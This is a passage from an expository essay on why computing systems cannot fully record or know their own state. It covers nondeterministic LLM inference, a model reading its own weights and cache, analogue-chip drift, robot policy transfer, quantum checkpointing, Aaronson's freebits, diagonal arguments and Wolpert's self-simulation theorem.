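|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 320 |
| float16 | 10 | 45 |
| float32 | 23 | 0 |

In a separate float16 test, the choice changed only when the two best candidates had almost equal scores. Training the model to separate its top candidates reduced these changes by 35%.

A server can also prevent the problem by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted this approach. But Gond and colleagues found that a single request that needs a repeatable answer can slow a whole batch by 56%.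 Their alternative produces tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size and returns to the last matching token if any differ. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through this check.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem". That seems right, because the server as a whole is already deterministic and gives the same answers to the same requests in the same batches. But even if a saved conversation contains every bit of its own state, it is an incomplete record of what determines the next token, because it leaves out the other users' requests, which affect the arithmetic.

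Restoring the random-number state does not make the arithmetic reproducible, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats as a separate problem from the sampler's random choices. Recomputing a cache from text can also change the last digits of its values, because the server processes the old tokens together instead of one at a time. Saving the cache itself avoids this. Similarly, Stoyanov and colleagues copy the GPU's state directly because recording and repeating the commands sent to the GPU, as earlier tools did, could produce a different state.

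### When a model reads its own checkpoint

If someone gave Qwen3-235B a file of its own weights, reading the file would not change the weights, so the file would remain correct, like von Neumann's passive plan. But the file would be far too long to read at once. Even at one token per weight, it would be about 900,000 times as long as the 262,144 tokens the 2025 version of the model can handle. The model would have to read it in pieces or write programs to analyse it.

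The cache is different because reading changes it. To read one number from its cache, the model has to take in at least one token, and each token adds 96,256 numbers to the cache. The more the model reads, the more it has left to read. A saved cache does not grow, but the model could read all of it only if the saved conversation had at most two tokens.

The model does not need to read the cache, though, because the weights and the text of the conversation, which it already has, together determine the cache. With the file of weights, it has a description of its whole present logical state except for rounding differences and the sampler. This is like the three-bit observer that could work out the third bit from a rule. Breuer's theorem does not apply as long as the rule holds, but here the rule holds only if the file contains the model's own weights and nobody has altered the cache.

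The model cannot establish either from the conversation alone. It could run the file on another computer and compare the answers with its own, but as with Moore's sealed machines, agreement on a finite number of tests does not rule out a difference on other tests. An outside technician could compare the file with the working memory bit by bit.

Under Wolpert's definition, knowing something requires the ability to answer questions about it. A computer therefore doesn't gain self-knowledge merely by saving its state to a file, even if the file is certainly correct, just as a person can carry her complete genome on a memory stick without knowing her blood group.

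A model that can run the file of its own weights can answer some questions about itself, such as how it would reply to a particular prompt. Any other model with the same file and computer could do the same, so the first model needs no special access to itself. Questions about all possible prompts are much harder. There are about 10⁵² prompts of ten tokens, so the model cannot try them all, and answering such questions would require understanding how its weights work.

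The copy can predict the model's next reply to the conversation as it stands, but once that prediction is added to the conversation, the model's reply may change. If the user has asked the model to contradict whatever the copy predicts, the model is in the same position as the machine with the inverter.

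## Machines whose state cannot simply be read out

A snapshot works for digital machines because each memory cell holds one of a few well-separated values, usually two. A copier can read the value exactly and store it in any other working cell. An analogue chip's values are not well separated. A robot's behaviour depends on its motors and surroundings as well as its memory, and a quantum processor's state can change when someone measures it.

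### Weights stored as conductances

An analogue computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage. In many analogue chips for neural networks, including *neuromorphic* chips, whose design imitates the brain, each weight is the *conductance* of a tiny component, which is the current it passes per volt. If we put 0.1 volts across a component of 50 microsiemens, 5 microamps flow, so the component multiplies the input by the weight. The currents from components on a shared wire add together. The chip therefore does its calculations where the weights are stored, saving the energy a digital computer spends moving them.

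In an idealised model, a conductance has infinitely many digits, so no finite record could hold it. But *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an analogue machine that has to tolerate small disturbances can compute only what a digital computer can, so the extra digits don't extend what it can compute. A copy therefore needs only the digits that can be distinguished from the chip's own noise.

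Syed, Coccia and colleagues measured this noise at IBM (*Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, 2026). Their memory cells use a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. Pulses of current set a cell's weight by changing how much of the material is glassy.

Each reading of a cell fluctuates, which engineers call *read noise*. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) finds that shorter reads are noisier, but a longer read averages out only the faster fluctuations. The conductance of a partly glassy cell also *drifts* downwards. In the standard model, it is proportional to *t*^(−ν), where *t* is the time since writing. The median ν in one version of the IBM cells was 0.006. With that exponent, conductance falls from its value one second after writing by about 5% in an hour and about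 10% in a year.

Warming the glassy material from 27 to 37 °C would raise its conductance by about 44%, based on the values Syed and colleagues measured. A thin conducting layer next to the material reduces the rise to roughly 13%.

To write a weight, the chip pulses the cell, reads it, and repeats this until the reading is close enough to the target. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a chip can therefore write a weight accurately only if it can read the weight accurately.

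Despite these errors, a small array of the IBM cells multiplied matrices with more than 5 bits of precision, compared with the usual 3 or 4 for similar memories. A file of the weights could therefore use fewer bits per weight than the 16 in a typical digital checkpoint and lose little that affects the chip's calculations.

But the file would slowly go out of date. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model of drift in another kind of cell, in which the average shift and the spread between cells both grow with the logarithm of time. A single correction for the whole chip can undo the average shift but not the spread. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in cells that store weights as trapped charge, adjusting the read voltage helps preserve a network's accuracy as the charge leaks away.

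### Mortal computation

Loading the saved weights into another chip is harder than reading them, because two analogue chips of the same design never match exactly. *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) describes a test of software-trained weights in circuits whose transistors switch on at slightly different voltages.

| Typical mismatch between transistors | Accuracy with copied weights |
|---|---|
| 1.3 millivolts | 93.3% |
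| 3 millivolts | 86.7% (median of ten circuits) |
| 5 millivolts | 76.7% (median of ten circuits) |

With the copied weights, the four worst circuits got only 53–63% right. Further training on those circuits, starting from those weights, raised their accuracy to 88–96%.

In 2022, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested accepting such differences and letting each network learn to use the peculiarities of its own hardware. The learned weights would be useless on any other chip. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes Hinton calling such a computation "mortal: it dies with the hardware". An ordinary program is immortal in this sense because it can run on any suitable machine. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that mortal hardware is attractive because a chip that calculates with its own physics can use less energy than one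 that imitates the same process digitally.

Hinton's paper also introduced the *forward-forward algorithm*, which trains each layer of a network using only forward runs, so the chip needs no circuits for sending error signals backwards. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) used versions of this method to train two-layer networks on up to 8,064 *memristors*, components whose conductance depends on earlier voltage pulses. The networks identified four species of bear with about 89.5% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for standard training, and kept their accuracy for at least a month.

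The group also set 3,456 memristors to conductances between 16 and 100 microsiemens. After 90 days, 90.7% of them had drifted by less than 3 microsiemens. Reading can also alter a memristor. In a 25-hour test of repeated reading, a network with conventionally written weights lost nearly three percentage points of accuracy, but networks trained with the group's gentler pulses remained stable.

These networks are less mortal than Hinton's term suggests. To save time, Renaudineau and colleagues measured the memristors' conductances and computed the two-layer networks' sums in software. The measurements therefore recorded the weights accurately enough for an ordinary computer to run the networks without the memristors.

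Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea. A mortal computation might be an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows, or it might use properties of the hardware that go beyond ordinary computation. The memristor networks fit the first reading.

Noise limits how exactly anyone can copy an analogue network, but no known principle forbids a copy that works equally well. Ulmann and colleagues conclude that engineers must at least fine-tune a network on the chip that will run it, and sometimes recalibrate it later, which adds expense. Designers can make exact copying possible again by limiting each memory cell to, for example, 16 well-separated levels and splitting longer numbers across several cells. The memory then has a logical state like that of a digital machine.

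### What a robot's saved program leaves out

A robot's *policy*, the program that chooses its movements, is usually digital, so its owner can save it like any other program. But the saved copy may not work in another robot. According to *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026), a laboratory that downloads a published policy may find that it almost always fails, even on a task it was trained on.

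Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, compared two robot arms of the same model, made in 2022 and 2024. They recorded the commands for one movement and replayed them on both arms. The original arm strayed from the recorded path by 6.3 millimetres on average, and the other by 32.6. A policy trained on the original arm to lift a box onto a desk succeeded 98% of the time on that arm and 18% on the other.

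Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to wear, manufacturing variation and details such as cable tension. Their method, SPACE, measures only the combined effect of these things. The policy chooses how the robot's hand should move, and an adapter converts this into a command:

command = *W* × movement + *b*.

The arm makes random movements for about a minute, and a computer finds *W* and *b* by fitting a straight-line relationship between the commands and the resulting motion. A movement has three components of position and three of rotation, so *W* and *b* together contain 42 numbers. The adapter keeps adjusting them during the task.

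| Change from the training conditions | Success of ordinary policy | Success with SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| Second arm | 18% | 84% |
| Box weighs 530 grams instead of 90 | 0% | 92% |
| Controller corrects errors 1.5 times as strongly | 0% | 100% |

Many combinations of friction and wear would give the same 42 numbers, so the numbers are a poor record of the arm's physical state. But they contain most of the information the arm needs to lift a box.

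This kind of calibration relies on the robot's own sensors. If a faulty sensor reads 10 millimetres whenever the hand moves 9, the adapter will choose commands that make the readings match the intended distance, and the hand will always fall 10% short. To find the error, someone has to compare the sensor with a camera or a ruler, as Boscovich's observers would have needed a ruler that did not shrink with them.

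*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that play video games by moving a joystick. To let an experiment resume exactly, their software saves the policy's weights and training state, which is enough to restore the program but does not include the condition of the robot's body. During development, screws came loose, plastic gears wore down and the joystick wore out.

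They then let policies learn for six hours on one robot and tested them on another of identical design. Performance was worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two games, they let learning continue on a new body, and performance improved in both.

*CLIFT* (2026) notes that nobody can reset a trial with a real robot to an identical state, because small differences in lighting, wear and object placement remain. Sensors help only if the robot's policy responds to them. In one of the paper's examples, a bottle slips from a robot's grip, and the robot continues the insertion empty-handed.

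Better sensors could measure a robot's temperature, friction and wear more accurately, so the obstacles here are noise and expense. According to quantum theory, the unknown quantum state of every atom in the gears can't be copied exactly, but a robot doesn't need that much detail to pick up a box.

### Saving a quantum computation

A quantum program applies a series of *gates*, operations that change the state of qubits. The Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into |+⟩ and |+⟩ back into |0⟩, so a program that applies it twice to |0⟩ always ends with 0.

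Suppose an operator tries to save this program halfway by measuring whether the qubit is 0 or 1. She gets each result half the time. When she later restores that value and resumes the program, the second gate puts the qubit into an equal superposition, so the program ends with 0 only half the time. *QMon* (2025) notes that the no-cloning theorem also stops a debugger from copying an unknown intermediate state for later inspection.

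As a quantum processor grows, the measured record falls further short of a full description of its state. Describing a general state of 50 qubits takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) complex numbers, but measuring each qubit gives only 50 bits.

As with a single qubit, the operator can instead save the known starting state and the list of gates, then run the gates again. Rerunning takes time, and it may fail if the program includes measurements with random results. If the later state depends on 20 such measurements, each equally likely to give 0 or 1, reruns will match all 20 results only about once in a million attempts. Rerunning also fails if someone else supplied a qubit in an unknown state. The operator could calculate the halfway state on an ordinary computer, but for 50 qubits the result would typically fill about 18 petabytes.

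Some measurements made partway through a quantum program do not disturb its state. *The Time-Space Complexity of Checking Multiple Assertions in Quantum Programs* (2026) studies *assertions*, which test whether the qubits have a property the programmer expects. In the two-gate program, for example, a test for |+⟩ between the gates would always pass and leave the qubit unchanged.

Error correction also relies on harmless measurements. *A Review and Collection of Metrics and Benchmarks for Quantum Computers* (2025) notes that many methods must measure some qubits during a program while the others remain in superposition. The simplest code spreads one qubit's state over three qubits, as *a*|000⟩ + *b*|111⟩. If noise flips the second qubit, the state becomes

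*a*|010⟩ + *b*|101⟩.

The machine then tests whether the first two qubits match and whether the last two match. Neither pair matches in either term of the superposition, so the second qubit must have flipped, and the machine flips it back. The tests reveal nothing about *a* or *b*, so they leave the superposition intact. This code corrects only a single flip, and practical codes use more qubits to correct other kinds of error.

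With good enough error correction, an operator could pause a quantum computation and resume it later, although noise limits the length of the pause. The no-cloning theorem prevents her from keeping a spare copy of an unknown state or resuming from it twice, regardless of her resources. If she knows the program, she could rerun it, but that takes more computing time.

### Aaronson's argument about uncopyable minds

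Anyone with a complete copy of a digital mind could run the copy to predict what the mind would do, or use it to restore the mind after a deletion. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether the same is true of a human brain. He suggests that deleting an emulated brain is at worst like damaging property if a backup exists, but that a biological brain may be impossible to back up. His argument, which he presents as speculation, has three steps.

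1. Some quantum states may have survived undisturbed since the early universe. Aaronson supposes that nobody can know these states or even assign them reliable probabilities. He calls them *freebits*.
2. Chaotic processes in the brain might amplify the effect of a freebit, for example by changing whether a nerve cell fires, until it affected a decision.
3. The no-cloning theorem would prevent anyone from copying the freebits in advance, so no predictor could reliably give even the odds of each decision.

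Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough for this argument. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the odds very accurately.

The argument fails if thought and memory depend only on larger-scale features of the brain, and microscopic detail adds only noise of a known kind. Such a brain would have something like a logical state, and the obstacles to copying it would be noise and expense. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* likewise objects that a computer could predict most of a person's decisions if the mind is mostly classical. It adds that predictable decisions can still be free, as Aaronson accepts.

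In a comment on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy finds it odd to connect what is special about humans with being unclonable and unpredictable. One reason to agree is that we regard someone as the same person from one minute to the next, even though their brain's exact quantum state constantly changes. An inexact copy with the same memories and character might therefore preserve whatever matters to identity, even if it soon made different decisions.

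Being uncopyable might also make no difference to experience. Suppose an engineer makes two identical digital minds and connects one of them to a source of freebits. The freebits would look to that mind like any other unpredictable input, so introspection probably could not reveal which of the two was copyable. The engineer could also disconnect the source, copy the rest of the mind and attach a different source to the copy. For Aaronson's conjecture to distinguish brains from such a machine, a brain's freebits would have to be inseparable from the rest of its thinking.

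## Which of these limits are diagonal arguments and which are not

An engineer can get a better record of an analogue chip or a worn robot by reducing the noise and improving the sensors. These improvements don't help a predictor whose forecast controls an inverter, because a diagonal argument shows that a correct forecast is logically impossible. Several authors have suspected that the same logic explains other limits on self-measurement, including those of quantum theory. Checking this requires the exact form of a diagonal argument.

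### The common form of diagonal arguments

Suppose we have a numbered list of items and a numbered list of yes-or-no properties that the items may have.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Property 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Property 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| New property | no | no | yes |

The new property reverses the answers on the diagonal, shown in bold. It differs from property 1 on item 1, from property 2 on item 2 and from property 3 on item 3, so it is not on the list.

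In symbols, let *f*(*n*, *k*) be the answer for property *n* and item *k*, and let α be the operation that swaps yes and no. The new property is *g*(*k*) = α(*f*(*k*, *k*)). If *g* were property *n* on the list, setting *k* = *n* would give

*f*(*n*, *n*) = α(*f*(*n*, *n*)).

This is impossible, because α changes every answer.

In 1969, William Lawvere proved a theorem that covers all arguments of this form. If a list includes every property this recipe can produce, then every operation on the answers has a *fixed point*, an answer it leaves unchanged. The operation "not" has no fixed point, so a system that can list properties and reverse answers always leaves some property off its list. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (Szangolies, 2018) names several famous results that share this structure.

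- Georg Cantor's items are whole numbers, and his properties are sets of whole numbers. His argument shows that no numbered list contains every such set.
- Alan Turing's items are program texts, and property *n* is "program *n* halts when given this text". If some program could decide whether any program halts, a programmer could use it to write one that halts on text *k* exactly when program *k* does not. That program would have to be on the list and also missing from it, so no program can decide halting in every case.
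- Kurt Gödel's properties are formulas about numbers, and the answer is whether a formal system can prove formula *n* for the number *k*. The reversed property, "the system cannot prove formula *k* for the number *k*", is itself a formula. Applied to its own number, it means "the system cannot prove this". If the system proves only truths, the statement is true but unprovable.

### Which limits survive without the reversal

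One way to test a physical limit is to take away the reversal and see whether the limit remains.

Wolpert's limit on inferring one's own answer is diagonal, since it disappears if nobody may ask the device whether its answer is no. Aerts's proof is also diagonal. It considers an observer in state *m* examining a system in the same state *m*, which corresponds to a diagonal cell, and its contradiction disappears without the reversed observer state.

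The proof of Breuer's theorem does not use a reversal. The observer made of the first two bits cannot tell 000 from 001, even if nothing in the world contradicts what it announces. The proof ends in a contradiction, as many impossibility proofs do, but only because one record would have to both point to a state and not point to it. The theorem involves self-reference, since the observer describes a system that includes itself, but self-reference without a reversal need not produce a paradox.

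Other limits would disappear if the laws of physics were different. The no-cloning proof would fail if quantum evolution were not linear. If isolated systems could merge two states into one, erasing a bit would not have to release heat. The limits Gonda and colleagues found also depend on the interactions their theory allows.

| Limit | Main assumption | Deciding step | Does an outside observer escape? | Does it affect a finite machine? |
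|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a machine that does the opposite | The forecast reaches the machine | Reversal | Yes, by sealing the forecast | Yes |
| Inferring one's own answer (Wolpert) | Any yes-or-no question about the answer is allowed | Reversal | Yes, but not for its own answer | Yes |
| Checking one's own accuracy (Aerts) | The observer must be right even in a reversed state | Reversal | Yes, but not for its own accuracy | Yes |
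| Telling apart all present states of the whole (Breuer) | Two states of the whole agree on the observer's part | The two states look alike from inside | Yes | Yes |
| Writing out the whole present state | One code must work for every state | The text would be longer than itself | Yes | Yes |
| Finding a sealed machine's starting state (Moore) | Each test merges some states | The difference is lost | No, unless she opens or copies the machine | Yes |
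| Measuring a classical particle completely | The instrument's starting state is partly unknown | Incompatible quantities | No | Yes, but it can still copy its bits |
| Copying an unknown quantum state | Quantum evolution is linear | Copying would change the overlap between states | No | Only if it contains such a state |
| Erasing old records | Isolated systems never merge states | The difference moves elsewhere, usually into heat | No | Yes |

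An outside observer is subject to the limits that rest on physical law, but not to those that rest on reversal or on being part of the system. The classical limit on particles applies to finite systems because the theory has a version in which each particle has only a few possible positions and momenta. Gonda and colleagues give the example of a particle with three of each, and so nine states.

### Does self-reference explain quantum measurement?

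Some authors think that self-reference might explain the physical limits too. Dalla Chiara (1977), in *Logical Self Reference, Set Theoretical Paradoxes and the Measurement Problem*, describes the quantum measurement problem as a question of "semantical closure", which is how far a consistent theory can include the objects and concepts of its own *metatheory*. A theory's metatheory is the theory we use to talk about it, including what its sentences refer to and whether they are true. Alfred Tarski had already proved one limit on this closure, that a consistent language capable of expressing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

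Aerts calls Dalla Chiara's paper "trail-blazing" and knows of no earlier one that connects these issues with quantum measurement. Breuer (1999), in *John von Neumann met Kurt Gödel*, asks whether self-reference underlies both the measurement problem and Gödel's theorem. Gödel seems to have had little patience for such ideas. In a story Szangolies repeats, he threw the physicist John Wheeler out of his office for suggesting a connection.

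Svozil applies Cantor's argument directly to measurement. Measurements serve as both the items and the properties, outcomes serve as the answers, and the disturbance caused by measuring replaces "not". If this disturbance changes every outcome, there is some self-inspection the system cannot carry out.

But this assumption is too strong, even in quantum theory. Measuring whether a qubit in |0⟩ is 0 or 1 leaves it in |0⟩, so the disturbance has a fixed point. Svozil also accepts that a classical measurement could in principle make the disturbance as small as one likes. His example is a very light pendulum acting as the observer of a very heavy one.

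Szangolies's more ambitious attempt starts from two principles that several reconstructions of quantum theory share. The first is that there is a maximum amount of information anyone can have about a system, and the second is that it is always possible to obtain new information about it. The two are compatible if new information makes old information out of date, as in Spekkens's toy theory. Szangolies derives the first principle from a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that is related to Gödel's, and the second from a diagonal argument.

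In the diagonal argument, the items are the states of a system and the properties are yes-or-no measurements on it. Szangolies assumes that one program can calculate the result of every measurement on every state. Reversing the diagonal then defines another measurement, *m*, whose result on state number *n* is the opposite of measurement number *n*'s result on that state. If *m* is number *g* on the list of measurements, its result on state *g* must be yes if it is no, and no if it is yes.

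Szangolies compares this to a superposition, since a system in state *g* can neither have the property nor lack it. A real measurement must still give a result, but no result is consistent with *g*, so the system must change state, which resembles collapse.

Szangolies (2020), in *Epistemic Horizons*, extends this to entangled pairs. Assuming a table that lists a result for every measurement is enough to derive a Bell inequality. Experiments violate the inequality, and Szangolies takes this as evidence that no such table exists.

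Both steps have problems. The contradiction shows only that *m* is not on the list. In that case no state *g* exists to produce a contradiction, and *m* has a definite result in every state, the opposite of the diagonal answer. Cantor's missing set is likewise an ordinary set. The argument therefore shows that no single program can predict every measurement, which is much weaker than showing that some measurement has no definite result.

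The Bell inequality involves only four yes-or-no quantities, so a table of four rows and 16 columns can list every combination of their values. No diagonal argument rules out such a table. Szangolies obtains the quantum correlations from toy systems in which only one property is decidable, but the diagonal argument does not establish that the number is one.

Szangolies also gives two reasons why quantum theory avoids the same contradiction. First, the recipe uses the number *k* twice, once for the property and once for the item, which he compares to cloning. Second, the quantum version of "not" has a fixed point, because swapping |0⟩ and |1⟩ leaves (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 unchanged.

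However, a machine can store *k* in ordinary bits, which it can copy. The fixed point also exists outside quantum theory. Swapping the probabilities of 0 and 1 leaves a fair coin toss unchanged, so ordinary randomness would provide the same escape.

Szangolies says that Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems, not physical ones, and suggests only that related principles may apply in physics. A better derivation might still show that they do. For now, the linearity of quantum mechanics explains why quantum states cannot be copied, without any need for self-reference.

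### Undecidability and finite machines

A problem is *undecidable* in the strict sense if no program can answer every case of it correctly. Such a problem must have infinitely many cases. A single yes-or-no question is decidable because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if we don't know which.

The results about physical systems that Szangolies cites also depend on unlimited size or length. Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no general procedure can determine whether a material has an energy gap above its lowest-energy state, but their proof concerns idealised materials of unlimited size. Jens Eisert and colleagues proved that no general procedure can determine whether a particular outcome can ever occur in a sequence of quantum measurements, but their proof allows the sequence to be any length.

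If a machine has finitely many states and known rules, a large enough second machine can determine anything about what it will do. For example, it can determine whether a deterministic eight-bit machine with no outside input will ever halt by simulating it for 256 steps. The eight-bit machine has only 256 states, so if it has not halted by then, it must have been in some state twice and will repeat the same cycle forever. The second machine needs eight bits to track the first machine's state, nine for a counter, and some room for the simulation program. This method would take far too long for a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the problem would still be decidable.

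Szangolies introduces his table of measurements with a coin. A coin has two states, so there are only four different yes-or-no measurements on it.

| Measurement | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it heads? | **yes** | no |
| 2. Is it heads or tails? | yes | **yes** |
| 3. Is it tails? | no | yes |
| 4. Is it neither? | no | no |

Reversing the diagonal gives "no, no", which is already on the list as measurement 4. This causes no contradiction because the coin has no fourth state.

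Cantor's argument still limits what a finite machine can list. An eight-bit memory has 256 states, but there are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) sets of those states, each corresponding to a yes-or-no property. The memory therefore has too few states to give each of its properties a different name. A 256-bit memory could hold any of the names, and a machine could check any one property with a table of 256 rows.

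Reversal still defeats a finite predictor whose forecast reaches the inverter. Breuer's limit applies to finite machines for a different reason. The two-bit observer lacks information about the third bit, and computation can't supply it unless some rule connects that bit with the other two. Turing's theorem, by contrast, applies even to someone who has a program's complete text and unlimited time to study it.

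### A computer that simulates its own universe

The difference between computing and obtaining information also matters for whether a computer could simulate the universe that contains it. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that this is impossible however powerful computers become, because the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that it is possible if the laws of the universe are deterministic and computable, the computer can run any program and extend its memory, and the computer's surroundings have finitely many states.

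1. Let *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*) be the state of the whole universe after *t* steps if the surroundings start in state *w* and the computer starts with program *n*. Since the laws are computable, some program computes *g*.
2. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text as an input. For any chosen *t*, there is therefore a program *n*\* that takes *w* and outputs *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*\*).
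3. When the computer runs *n*\* on *w*, it eventually halts. Its output is the complete state of the universe at step *t*, including its own memory at that step.

Kleene's proof also uses the diagonal, because it runs programs on their own text, but it has no reversal step, so it produces a self-description rather than a contradiction. The nested simulations do not continue forever, because at step *t* the simulated computer is still partway through its own simulation.

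Wolpert gives an example that he considers a mild form of cheating. The computer stores *w* and then does nothing but count to a chosen number, such as 100. It can work out what its memory held at step 100 because only the counter has changed. It then uses *w* to calculate the state of its surroundings at that step and writes down both.

When a computer simulates itself in this way, its output always arrives after the moment it describes, because a memory cannot hold a text longer than itself. This argument from length applies to every such computer, whereas a diagonal argument could show the delay only for computers built to contradict their own predictions.

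Wolpert also proves that no program can determine, for every possible universe, whether that universe can simulate itself. This is undecidability in the strict sense. The proof uses universes whose surroundings have infinitely many states.

The self-simulation theorem assumes that the computer receives *w*, the complete starting state of everything around it. In Wolpert's example, someone loads the current state of the rest of the universe, including her own, into a laptop. The theorem does not cover how she could learn that state. She would have to measure it, so the limits on measurement would apply. Wolpert leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem prevents self-simulation in a quantum universe.

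If she got the position of one electron wrong, the laptop could still run its program perfectly. It would simulate a slightly different universe, and the program could not detect the mistake.
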